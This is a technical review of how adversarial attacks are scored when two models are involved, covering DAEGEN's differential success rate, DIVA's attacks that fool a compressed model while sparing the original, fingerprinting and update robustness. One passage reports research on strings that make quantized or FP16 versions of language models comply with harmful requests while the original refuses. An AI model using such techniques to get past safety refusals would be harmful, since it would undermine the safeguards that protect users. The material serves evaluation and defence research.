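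DLFuzz's score of 0.918 is an ordinary success rate against one model, so it is not comparable with the other scores in the column. DLFuzz works on one network and looks for an altered image that the network labels differently from the seed. Matos Júnior and colleagues describe no second network for it, and they report separate scores of 0.933, 0.893 and 0.929 for individual networks.

The driving scores have a different problem, which is that Matos Júnior and colleagues don't state how far apart two steering angles must be to count as a disagreement. Some threshold is needed because two networks will almost never output exactly the same angle. In the paper's illustration, their angles already differ slightly on the seed. Without the threshold, readers can't tell how large a difference DAEGEN had to produce to get its perfect score.

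### Two readings of a changed output

An input made for model a meets the rule for one-model attacks if it "results in a different output when fed to b". This could mean that b's output differs from a's output on the same altered image, which is disagreement, or from b's own earlier output on the seed, which is transfer. According to the paper's introduction, Matos Júnior and colleagues compared the second model's outputs with those of the attacked model and counted the mismatches, so DSR measures disagreement.

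As the panda example showed, an input counts under only one of the two readings when the attack fools only a or leads both models to the same wrong label. It counts under both readings when the models give different wrong labels.

Published counts show how much the readings can differ in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 ImageNet images that five classifiers all labelled correctly. They ran an untargeted attack on one of the classifiers, VGG-16, and fooled it on every image. They then reported how often each of the other four was still right and, when wrong, how often it gave the same wrong label as VGG-16. These figures give the full counts.

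| Second model | Correct | Same wrong label as VGG-16 | Different wrong label | Transfer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 22 | 15 | 63 | 78 | 85 |
| ResNet-101 | 17 | 15 | 68 | 83 | 85 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 | 19 | 64 | 83 | 81 |
| GoogLeNet | 5 | 16 | 79 | 95 | 84 |

ResNet-152 has the lowest transfer count and ties for the highest disagreement count. Across the four models, transfer varies by 17 images and disagreement by only 4. Disagreement varies less because an attack that always fools model a fails to produce a disagreement only when model b gives the same wrong label. If model b gives a different wrong label or the correct one, the seed still counts as a disagreement.

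A high DSR therefore does not show that the second model withstood the attack. GoogLeNet disagreed with VGG-16 on 84 images and was wrong on 79 of them. The mix of outcomes also depends on the pair of models. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples tend to cause the same mistake in different models, but that different mistakes occur even between similar models, regardless of perturbation size.

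Two formulas in the DAEGEN paper don't match the disagreement reading. The condition for a successful attack is given as m₁(x) ≠ m₂(x), where x is the seed. Taken literally, it tests whether the models disagreed before any attack, so every attack would get the same score. The formula for the search requires the first model's label on the seed to differ from the second model's label on the altered image. If both models switch from "panda" to "gibbon", they satisfy this condition even though they still agree. Both formulas look like notation errors, since the prose and the one-model rule are consistent, but anyone who programs DSR from the formulas alone will compute a different quantity. The condition to use is a(x′) ≠ b(x′).

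### Tremba's low scores between VGG16 and VGG19

Tremba's two lowest scores come from the most closely related pair of models. Images made on VGG16 and shown to VGG19 scored 0.486, and images made on VGG19 and shown to VGG16 scored 0.445. No other pairing scored below 0.661. VGG16 and VGG19 share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers (16 and 19), so the scores are probably low because Tremba often led both models to the same wrong label. This is an inference, because Matos Júnior and colleagues don't report how often both models failed together.

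Other figures in the same results support it. Matos Júnior and colleagues saved the images made on VGG19 and tested each of the other models on them. MobileNetV2 gave a different label from VGG19 on 88.3% of the images, and VGG16 gave a different label from VGG19 on 44.5%. So on at least about 44% of the images, VGG16 gave the same label as VGG19 while MobileNetV2 did not. That shared label could have been the correct one if the attack had failed on VGG19, but Huang and Zhang report that untargeted Tremba fooled VGG19 every time, with an average of 88 queries. If it did as well here, VGG16 repeated VGG19's mistake on about 55% of the images.

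Such a high share is plausible for two models so alike. Liu and colleagues tested several models on adversarial images made for VGG-16. When ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which have less in common. Huang and Zhang also trained Tremba's generator partly on VGG16, so its perturbations suited that model before the search began.

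Simba scored 0.731 from VGG16 to VGG19, similar to its scores from VGG16 to the other models, so it shows no comparable drop. This is again consistent with Simba making small perturbations that seldom transfer.

So Tremba scores lower for doing what Huang and Zhang designed it to do. That suits a differential tester, but 0.769 doesn't measure Tremba's strength as an attack. Leaving out the VGG pair raises Tremba's average to 0.803 and Simba's only to 0.738, which widens Tremba's lead from about 4 percentage points to more than 6.

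### Whether the comparison was fair

DAEGEN's search widens the gap between two models, and DSR measures how often the models disagree. The other attacks never query the second model and do nothing to avoid fooling it too. Matos Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that "these techniques were not designed for that purpose".

An engineer who can query both models and wants to find disagreements has good reason to prefer DAEGEN, which is built for that task, and the results support that choice. The mismatch matters when comparing search methods. The results don't show that DAEGEN's search method is better than Simba's or Tremba's, because DAEGEN also differs from them in its objective and its access to the second model, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

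The stopping rule added to DAEGEN's advantage. DAEGEN could continue until the two models disagreed, for up to 10,000 queries. Simba stopped as soon as it fooled one model, after 559 queries on average, and that image was its only chance to produce a disagreement. Simba's search is random, so a second run would usually give a different image. If each run had an independent 73% chance of producing a disagreement, three runs would reach 98% using about 1,700 queries. The real gain would be smaller, because a seed that fails once is more likely to fail again. Still, most of the gap between 0.731 and 0.992 might disappear if Simba could use all the queries it was allowed.

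The query counts need similar caution. If the 27% of seeds on which Simba failed had each used all 10,000 queries, its average over all runs would be at least 2,700, but the reported average is 559. Either the average leaves out the failures, or most of them ended early with an image on which the two models agreed. In their own tests, Huang and Zhang count failures at the full query limit, but only as many as it takes to bring each method up to the success rate of the best one. The same correction here would give about 3,000 queries for Simba, 2,600 for Tremba and 950 for DAEGEN, so DAEGEN would need the fewest queries instead of the most. These figures are too high if the failures ended early. The ranking may therefore depend on how the failures ended and whether the averages include them, and neither is reported.

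*DiverGet* (2022), which describes a later two-model search, gives both versions of a similar figure. The search's average time to find its first disagreement was about 7 seconds over all seeds and about 2 seconds over only the successful ones. It is also unclear what counts as one query for DAEGEN. If a query is one image sent to both models, 950 queries are 1,900 model calls.

The number of seeds behind each score is also uncertain. With 100 seeds, every score for a single pair should have at most two decimal places, but DAEGEN's include 0.989, 0.988 and 0.977. These scores would fit one or two failures among 80 to 95 seeds. Perhaps the evaluators dropped images that a model already mislabelled, as Huang and Zhang did in their tests, or perhaps they averaged several runs. If they kept those images, any image on which the models already disagreed would count as a success for an attack that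 left it unchanged. This uncertainty is too small to explain DAEGEN's lead of more than 20 points, but it does affect small differences between attacks, as does sampling error.

### A fairer test

The cleanest test of whether a two-model objective helps is to change only the objective. An evaluator could run Simba once as designed, keeping steps that lower model a's confidence in the correct label, and once keeping steps that widen the gap between a and b. DAEGEN could likewise run with its usual score and with one that uses only model a. If the two-model version does better under both search methods, the objective explains the improvement. If Simba with the new objective matches DAEGEN, then DAEGEN's pixel-by-pixel search adds no benefit.

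There is some evidence that the objective matters. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares two black-box searches for images on which a model and its compressed copy disagree. The paper's own tool, DFLARE, favours changes that increase the difference between the two models' outputs or produce outputs not seen before. The older tool, DiffChaser, searches for images on which either model's prediction is uncertain, without comparing the models. DFLARE found a disagreement for every seed image, using 25 queries on average. DiffChaser needed more than 3,600 queries on average, and on ImageNet it succeeded for only about 20% of the seeds.

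This suggests that querying two models is not enough if the search never compares their outputs. But the tools also search differently, so this isn't a clean test. DFLARE tries one new image at a time, whereas DiffChaser evolves a population of images and sends many of them to both models in each round. This must account for much of the difference in the number of queries.

A fair test would also give every attack the same total number of queries, counting calls to both models. A one-model attack would need to be allowed to use its remaining queries after fooling model a. It could check the image on model b with one query, then continue or start again if the two models agreed. This keeps the attack's own search method and removes the disadvantage of stopping early. Reporting DSR at several query limits would also help, since the ranking of methods may change between 500 and 5,000 queries.

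Finally, the test needs a control with random noise. Any change to an image can make two models disagree, so a DSR means little until the evaluator knows how often random noise of the same size does so. Liu and colleagues ran such a control for transfer, adding random noise to their 100 images at about the same average distortion as their attacks, roughly 23 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Every classifier still labelled more than 66% of the noisy images correctly, while most of the attacked images fooled the other models. Noise of that size was far less effective than the attacks, but it can still cause a fair number of errors, and some of those will be disagreements.

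The distortion in the DAEGEN experiment was much smaller. An L2 distance of 5.9 on a 224-by-224 image corresponds to about 4 levels, so noise would probably cause fewer disagreements there, though Matos Júnior and colleagues didn't measure how many. The natural control for DAEGEN is its own search with the selection switched off, accepting every random pixel until the image is as far from the seed as DAEGEN's images were. The unaltered seeds should also go through both models, to show how much the models already disagreed.

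### What later work uses instead

Matos Júnior and colleagues posted the DAEGEN paper in July 2020 and have not revised it since. Other papers don't seem to have adopted the name Differential Success Rate, and nobody appears to have published a criticism of the score. Researchers have continued to study two-model testing under other names, often with measures that avoid some of the problems above.

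Matos Júnior and colleagues call DAEGEN the first black-box technique for finding difference-inducing adversarial examples, but in 2019 *DiffChaser* had already presented a black-box search for disagreements between versions of a model. DiffChaser would have been a more informative comparison than Simba or Tremba because, like DAEGEN, it queries both models and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

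Tian and colleagues score a search by the share of seeds for which it finds a disagreement, along with the time and queries it needs. This share is effectively DSR for two-model attacks, but they improve on it by starting only from seeds on which the two models agree, so an existing disagreement cannot count as a success.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) moved further from DSR in *DiffGAN*. Their method creates new pictures with an image generator, rather than altering seeds, and searches for ones on which two models differ. A share of seeds would have no meaning here, so they count the disagreements found in a fixed time. They also check whether people can still recognise the images and how varied the images are, since a tool could score well on the count alone by finding the same fault repeatedly.

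Aghababaeyan and colleagues also had people label samples of the resulting images, which let them separate the cases that DSR combines. For one pair of digit classifiers, both models were wrong on 13.7% of the sampled images from DiffGAN and 23.8% of those from a rival method, DRfuzz. The researchers wanted to learn which model to trust on which kind of image. Images that both models get wrong don't help with that, but DSR counts them as much as any other disagreement.

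Aghababaeyan and colleagues left one-model attacks out of their comparison. They cite Tian and colleagues, who found that only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples for handwritten digits caused two models to disagree, a rate of 0.2%, compared with more than 70% for Simba and Tremba. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues study a model and its compressed copy, which tend to make the same mistakes, whereas most pairs in the DAEGEN experiment combine models with different designs. A digit also has only nine possible wrong labels, so two models that both fail are more likely to give the same one.

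The result is a good reason to avoid one-model attacks when testing a compressed copy, but a weaker reason to leave them out of DiffGAN's evaluation, which uses models that different teams developed independently. For such models, the DAEGEN results suggest that an ordinary one-model attack could find disagreements on a large share of seeds. The contrast also means that the DSR of a one-model attack depends as much on the pair of models as on the attack, so a score from one pair is a poor predictor of the score on another.

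## Scoring attacks that must fool one model and spare the other

When a compressed model and its original disagree, compression may have introduced a fault (only the compressed model is wrong) or removed one (only the original is wrong). The difference matters to an engineer, but Tian and colleagues count both cases as "deviated behavior" because their definition requires only that the two predictions differ. A directional score, such as the evasive success rate, distinguishes the two cases.

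Which model is wrong matters even without an attack. Hao and colleagues found 1,876 images that either MobileNet or its quantized version classified correctly, but not both. The quantized version was correct on 677 of them. For DenseNet121, the quantized version was correct on 816 of 2,383 such images.

### How DIVA works

Companies often send compressed copies of a model to phones and cameras and keep the original on a server, where engineers use it to check suspicious inputs. An image that fools only the copies would pass this check. DIVA searches for such images by maximising this score:

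L = p_original(y) − c · p_compressed(y)

Each p is the probability a model gives to the correct label y for the altered image. The constant c is 1 by default, and a larger value puts more weight on fooling the compressed model. DAEGEN's score uses the absolute gap between two outputs, so it can rise whichever model fails. DIVA's score keeps the sign, so the search always moves toward images that the compressed model gets wrong and the original gets right.

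DIVA uses the gradients of both models and takes small steps, as PGD does. Hao and colleagues allowed 20 steps within an L∞ budget of 8/255. In one example, both models correctly labelled a photograph of a pineapple with at least 98.5% confidence. After the attack, the original model still labelled it a pineapple, with 76.1% confidence, but the compressed model labelled it a cairn (a pile of stones), with 79.2% confidence.

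### Top-1 success, top-5 success and confidence delta

Hao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the compressed model is wrong and the original is still right. They started from 3,000 images that all the models classified correctly, so their top-1 success rate is the same as the evasive success rate for attacks meant to fool the compressed model.

Their top-5 success rate is stricter. The compressed model's wrong label must also be absent from the original's five highest-ranked labels. This excludes near misses, such as when the compressed model picks a similar breed of dog that the original ranked second. (In the top-5 matching rate of Su and colleagues, looking at five labels made success easier.)

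The confidence delta is the original model's probability for the correct label minus the compressed model's. For the pineapple, it is at least 55 percentage points, because the compressed model had at most 20.8% left for "pineapple". The delta averaged 7.9 points before any attack, 18.6 to 25 after PGD, and 56.6 to 72.4 after DIVA.

The confidence delta can be large even when neither model changes its label. If the original model gives the correct label 95% confidence and the compressed model gives it 60%, the delta is 35 points although both are right. When c is 1, DIVA's objective is to maximise this delta, so we should expect DIVA to score highest on it. The top-1 rate is better evidence that the attack achieved its purpose.

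The choice between top-1 and top-5 success can change which attack ranks higher. Hao and colleagues tested a black-box version of DIVA, which runs on stand-ins for both models. Its top-1 success rates, 30.3% to 77.2%, were higher than PGD's, but its top-5 rates, 17.6% to 21%, were lower.

### The cost of sparing the original

With full access to both models, DIVA had an evasive success rate of 92.3% to 97% across quantized versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121. PGD, run on the quantized model alone, had a rate of 30.2% to 50.9%. PGD fooled the quantized models slightly more often than DIVA, but it usually fooled the originals too.

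| Result on ResNet50 | PGD | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized model wrong | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Quantized model wrong, original right | 40.8% | 96.9% |
| Both wrong (the difference) | 57.9% | 0.1% |

Dividing PGD's 57.9% by its 98.7% shows that about 59% of its successes on the quantized model also fooled the original. This is the conditional transfer rate with the quantized model as the source. On clean-correct seeds, the two rates are related as follows:

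evasive success = white-box success × (1 − conditional transfer)

An attacker can therefore improve evasive success by fooling the compressed model more often or by transferring less to the other model. PGD already fooled the compressed model almost every time, so nearly all of DIVA's advantage comes from lower transfer.

The evasion cost is how much success on the compressed model an attacker gives up to spare the original. Hao and colleagues measured it by comparing how often PGD and DIVA fooled the compressed model, whether or not they also fooled the original. DIVA's success rate was 1.7 points lower than PGD's on ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and 3.6 points lower on MobileNet. Raising c to 10 reduced the gap to about 1 point or less on all three, but also lowered the average evasive success rate. A paper should therefore report the evasion cost and the evasive success rate for the same value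 of c.

An attacker may have only the compressed model, since it can be extracted from a phone. Hao and colleagues simulated this by training a full-precision stand-in to imitate the compressed model, then running DIVA on the two. The evasive success rate, measured on the compressed model and the real original, was still 71.1% to 96.2%. They also tested a face-recognition model that was 99.4% accurate in its original form and 99.0% accurate when quantized. With full access to both versions, DIVA succeeded on 98% of images, so evasive inputs can be common even when the two versions have similar accuracy.

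### Pruned and adversarially trained models

Pruning compresses a model by setting its least important weights to zero. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, it changed the models far more than quantization did, with clean disagreement of 17.1% to 33.5%, compared with 6.3% to 8.1% for quantization. DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images, but PGD's top-1 rate was much closer to DIVA's than it had been on the quantized models. Hao and colleagues suggest that the pruned models differed so much from the originals that PGD could fool them without affecting the originals.

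Evasive success, like DSR, therefore depends on the pair of models as well as the attack. An ordinary attack on the same pair is a useful baseline because its score shows how easily an attack can fool one model and spare the other without being designed to.

The results were very different when Hao and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained ResNet50 and ran both attacks again. PGD's evasive success rate was 10.5%, and DIVA's was 12.8% with c set to 5.

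The quantized model's accuracy was only 22.63% under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA, so these low rates do not mean that it was hard to fool. If all the seeds were clean-correct, as in the main experiment, PGD fooled the quantized model on about 77% of them. About 86% of those successes also fooled the original. The evasive success rate was low mainly because the same attacks fooled both models. It should therefore be reported beside the white-box success rate, which measures how often the attack fools the compressed model.

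The 12.8% is also below DIVA's best rate. Hao and colleagues report that c = 1.5 worked best here, with evasive success "10.1% higher compared to PGD". This must mean percentage points, since a relative increase would give only 11.6%, less than the 12.8% for c = 5. DIVA's best rate was therefore about 20.6%, nearly twice PGD's.

### Why separate accuracies are not enough

As with disagreement, the two models' separate error rates only set limits on evasive success. In *Spear*, Yu, Chen and colleagues present another attack meant to harm a compressed model and spare the original, but they report each model's accuracy separately. If the original's accuracy under attack is D and the compressed model's is C, the share of inputs on which only the compressed model fails is at least D − C and at most the smaller of D and 1 − C.

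In one test by Yu and colleagues, an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 kept 20.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. If the original model kept 60% on the same images (an invented figure), the share of images that fooled only the 8-bit version would be between about 40% and 60%. For object detection, they list the original's scores under three older attacks but not under Spear, so those figures don't show whether Spear spared it.

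A gap between two success rates can also exist before the attack. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) searched for a string that would make a 4-bit version of the language model Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the original refused. With the string added to 426 test requests, the 4-bit version complied with 46.2% and the original with 32.6%, a gap of 13.6 points. But the gap was already 8.2 points without the string, so the attack added only 5.4 points, mostly because the original complied less often.

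Subtracting the two compliance rates also subtracts the requests on which only the original complied, so the share on which only the 4-bit version complied could be higher than 13.6%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by checking both versions of a model on each request. They ran each model in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, and counted a success when the FP16 version complied with a harmful request and the BF16 version refused. An attack that targeted only the FP16 version succeeded on 50% of requests for Vicuna-7B and 8% for Llama-2-7B. A search that used both versions succeeded on 72% and 68%.

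They then reversed the roles, so that the BF16 version had to comply and the FP16 version had to refuse. The success rate of the two-model search fell from 92% to 72% on Mistral-7B but rose from 68% to 72% on Llama-2-7B. Each test used 50 requests, so the fall is ten requests. The rise is only two and could easily be chance.

### Transfer between full-precision and compressed models

The evasive success of an ordinary attack depends on how often its images transfer between a model and its compressed copy. Studies disagree on this rate. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) reports that quantization weakens transfer between models with the same architecture but improves it between different architectures. In *David and Goliath* (2024), transfer from full-precision to quantized models depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

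Rounding explains some of this variation. According to *David and Goliath*, quantization can remove small perturbations but amplify larger ones. The accuracy of 8-bit models therefore fell in steps as the perturbation grew. An attack with a budget just below a step could seem to transfer poorly, and a slightly larger budget could reverse that result.

More recent results also vary with the attack. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) found that images made on stand-in models transferred equally well to 8-bit hardware and full-precision models. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) tested adversarial patches, small visible squares placed on an image. They made the patches on full-precision models and applied them to quantized ones. On the classifier ResNet-56, the LAVAN patch's success rate fell from 86.4% at full precision to 73.1% at 2 bits, while the GAP patch's fell from 84.4% to 47.9%.

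Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, compared pruning with quantization on models that classify brain signals recorded while people imagine moving. They measured transfer by how much it lowers the target's accuracy, relative to a direct attack:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. The table shows the results for the network EEGNet. The PGD column gives accuracy under a direct attack.

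| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Efficiency from the original | Efficiency to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 22.8% | – | – |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The original, pruned and 8-bit versions have nearly the same accuracy, both with and without a direct attack, but the transfer figures show that pruning changed the model more than 8-bit conversion did. The pruned version's gradients also differ more from the original's. Their cosine similarity to the original's, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.921, compared with 0.998 for the 8-bit version.

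Evasive inputs can be common even when transfer efficiency is high. More than half of the PGD images that fooled the quantized ResNet50 also fooled the original, yet DIVA found an evasive image for nearly every seed. Rehman and Shafique used only one-model attacks, so their results don't show how rare evasive inputs are.

### Conferrability

A company may suspect that a rival is running a stolen copy of its model. It can test this with a fingerprint, a set of inputs to which the original and its copies give the same unusual answers but independently trained models do not. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, built fingerprints from adversarial examples. They rated each example by its conferrability:

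conferrability = T(copies) · (1 − T(independent models))

Here T is the share of models in a group that give the input a chosen wrong label. If 17 of 18 copies and 2 of 18 independent models give that label, the conferrability is 0.94 × 0.89, or about 0.84. An example that makes every model give the chosen label scores zero, although a transfer attacker would consider it perfect.

The conferrability score differs from evasive success because it does not require the independent model to classify the input correctly. Any label other than the chosen one counts as sparing that model, even if it is wrong. Conferrability is therefore closer to a directional version of the matching rate.

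Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies and 18 independent models and kept only examples with a conferrability of at least 0.95. If T counts labels, as in their definition, only a perfect score passes, because a single failure among the copies lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944. They then tested the method on five new copies and five new independent models, using small images from ten classes.

| Perturbation budget | Copies giving the chosen label | Independent models giving it | Mean conferrability |
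|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

The larger budget improved transfer to the copies, but it improved transfer to the independent models even more, so conferrability fell by half. The larger budget is therefore better for a transfer attack but worse for a fingerprint. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models. Its fingerprints use text prefixes, and stronger prefixes can also affect independent models.

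Even at the smaller budget, the independent models gave the chosen label 42% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues point out that many of the examples turn one class into a similar one, such as a cat into a dog. An independent model that misclassifies an altered cat image is likely to choose "dog" as well.

The fingerprint can work with a mean conferrability of only about 0.5, because the owner judges a suspect model by its answers to many inputs. In a test with ten copies and ten independent models, every copy matched the original on more of the fingerprint than any independent model did. Examples from IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint, barely separated the two groups. They succeeded on 17.6% of tries against copies and 16.3% against independent models.

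A thief can remove the fingerprint by making the copy with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.025, such copies gave the chosen label 15% of the time, below the 75% that Lukas and colleagues required to identify a copy. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) still describes adversarial training as a "unique threat" to fingerprints of this kind. A high conferrability score therefore applies only to copies made in ways similar to those tested.

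### Robustness lost in an update

Developers also replace models with newer versions, and an update can introduce errors even if average accuracy improves. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found that the share of negative flips is often about as large as the accuracy gain from the update.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. They ran the same attack separately on each model and counted a robustness negative flip when it failed on the old model but succeeded on the new one:

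robustness lost = share of seeds where old(x′) = y and new(x″) ≠ y

The image x′ is the attack's best attempt against the old model, and x″ is its best attempt against the new one. A robustness negative flip is stricter than evasive success because the old model must withstand the attack aimed directly at it. For DIVA to succeed, the original model only has to classify one altered image correctly, even though it might misclassify another within the same budget.

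The two scores can therefore differ widely. PGD fooled the quantized ResNet50 on 98.7% of images. If the original model is about as easy to fool directly, it has almost no robustness to lose, yet DIVA's evasive success rate on this pair was 96.9%.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven adversarially trained image classifiers, numbered from 1 (least robust) to 7 (most robust), on 2,000 test images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Replacing a model with a more robust one still lost robustness on roughly 2% to 6% of images. The table shows three of these updates. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the fall in error under attack equals the robustness gained minus the robustness lost.

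| Update | Old error under attack | New error under attack | Robustness lost | Robustness gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 to 5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% |
| Model 5 to 7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 4.95% | 8.90% |
| Model 1 to 7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% |

The first update lowered the error rate by less than one point, or 18 images, because the new model gained robustness on 144 images but lost it on 126. A user who depended on the old model's behaviour on those 126 images would notice a decline that doesn't show in the average.

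Some of the flips may come from the attack rather than the models. If the attack misses an adversarial image for the old model but finds one for the new model, the seed counts as lost robustness even if the old model was equally vulnerable. Running the attack twice on the old model with different random starts would show how many flips occur without any update.

Reducing ordinary negative flips can also greatly increase the loss of robustness. For the update from model 2 to model 5, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the new model to keep the old model's correct answers on unaltered images. Ordinary negative flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12%, but the share of images that lost robustness rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. Their own method, which includes adversarial examples in the fine-tuning, prevented this large increase. Across the ten updates they tested, however, it reduced the loss of robustness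 by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply replacing the old model.

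## Choosing seeds, budgets and source models for a fair comparison

Before running an attack, an evaluator chooses the seeds, the perturbation budget, the amount of computing and the source model. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between a good attack and a poor one. Comparisons across two models need extra care because the models differ in the errors they make without an attack and in the computing they take to run.

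### Seeds

Suppose two models disagree on 20% of unaltered inputs. An attack that changes nothing then has a disagreement rate of 0.20, so a real attack that scores 0.25 may have achieved very little. This baseline score depends on the metric and on which seeds the evaluator keeps.

The next table shows do-nothing scores for 1,000 invented inputs. Both models label 700 of them correctly, only source A is right on another 100, only target B on another 100, and both give the same wrong label to the last 100.

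| Seeds kept | Number | Disagreement | Transfer success (B wrong) | Evasive success (only A wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B correct | 800 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| A and B agree | 800 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Both correct | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who wants only the transfer success rate needs to keep only the seeds that the target labels correctly. The same filter makes the evasive success rate less accurate than using no filter. It removes only inputs that B got wrong, which never counted as evasive successes, so the 100 false successes become a larger share of the total.

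Tian and colleagues keep the seeds on which the two models agree. This suits differential testing because it needs no labels, but it keeps inputs that both models already get wrong. An attack that changes nothing scores zero on all three metrics only when both models classify every seed correctly.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of skipping the filter. It compared 23 attacks on 5,000 images that four ordinary classifiers all labelled correctly, then also tested the altered images on defended classifiers that the filter did not cover. One adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 22.2% of the unaltered images, and PGD's success rate against it was 22.1%, so the attack had no visible effect.

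A typical sign of this error is a column in which weak and strong attacks score about the same. Zhao and colleagues list 25 results for the adversarially trained classifier, and 24 of them lie between 21.7% and 26.0%. The exception, at 62.0%, is a version of RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained source model. The table also gives each model's clean accuracy, so readers can subtract the clean error. That leaves a gain of about 40 points for RFA and no more than 4 for any other attack.

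Subtraction is only a rough correction, since an attack can also undo errors. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on unfiltered test images. When one of these, SSAH, was run on a defended source model, defended ImageNet classifiers mislabelled 28.19% of the altered images, compared with 28.34% of the unaltered ones. Subtraction has the same problem when applied to disagreement. If an attack creates 100 disagreements and removes 60, the net gain is only 40, even though the attack made 160 changes.

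Filtering the seeds makes the results apply to fewer inputs. An image that every model labels correctly is probably easier than average, so attacks may succeed less often on the filtered seeds than on the inputs a deployed model receives. The filter also discards every input on which the models already differ. For the pruned classifiers of Hao and colleagues, these are between 17.1% and 33.5% of inputs, and an engineer checking a compressed model would want to look at them first.

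If every model must classify a seed correctly, fewer seeds remain as models are added. Su and colleagues had only 327 images left when they required all 18 classifiers to be correct. Adding one weak model can remove seeds for all the others and change scores that don't involve it.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) partly avoids this problem with a benchmark called TA-Bench. The benchmark uses 5,000 images that ten classifiers all label correctly, and it reports each target's accuracy under attack instead of the attack's success rate, so other researchers can add a target without choosing the seeds again. For the original ten classifiers, accuracy under attack is one minus the success rate. A new target may misclassify some of the images even without an attack, so researchers must also report its clean accuracy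 on the same images.

Conditional transfer rates need a second filter because, as attack R showed earlier, an attack that fools the source on only a few easy seeds can have a high rate. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) applies such a filter in comparing four defences that each put an extra component in front of a model. The evaluators attacked all four protected versions, kept only the seeds on which the attack succeeded against every one, and measured disagreement with the unprotected model on those seeds.

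All four defences are then judged on the same seeds. However, the weakest result limits the number of seeds, and the remaining ones are likely to be the easiest to attack. If attack R were in the comparison, at most 20 of the 1,000 seeds would be left.

### Perturbation budget and stopping rule

Some attacks stop at their first success, while others use the whole budget. Comparing the two kinds by success rate alone is unfair, because larger changes succeed more often whatever the method. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), raising one attack's maximum distortion from 7.14% to 28.57% increased its average transfer rate from 14.70% to 55.53%. A comparison may be unfair in this way when the attack with the higher success rate also has the larger average distance between its images and their seeds. In the DAEGEN experiment, for example, Tremba's images were more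 than three times as far from their seeds as Simba's.

In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) made an early attempt to correct for the distance between original and adversarial images. They clipped the output of three attacks to an L∞ limit and also measured SSIM, an index of structural similarity between two images. Clipping reduces perturbations that exceed the limit but leaves those well below it unchanged.

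Plotting success against distance gives a more complete answer. For each seed, the evaluator records the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds. The height of the curve at distance D is the share of seeds with a recorded distance of D or less. If one attack's curve is above another's everywhere, that attack is better at any budget. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget.

Even two points on the curve can be informative. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 at budgets of 16/255 and 4/255, and tested the images on three other ordinary classifiers. The table gives average transfer success at each budget, and white-box success on the ResNet-50 at 4/255.

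| Attack | Transfer, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | White-box, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 99.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 99.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 100.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 94.2% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 100.0% |

OPS has the highest transfer success at both budgets, though its rate falls from 71.9% to 14.3%. P2FA is 13 points ahead of FAP at the larger budget and level with it at the smaller one. BFA drops from second place to fourth, but with 500 images the gaps between BFA, AWT and MEF are too small to rank them. All seven attacks still fool the source model at 4/255, so the lower rates are due to weaker transfer rather than failed searches.

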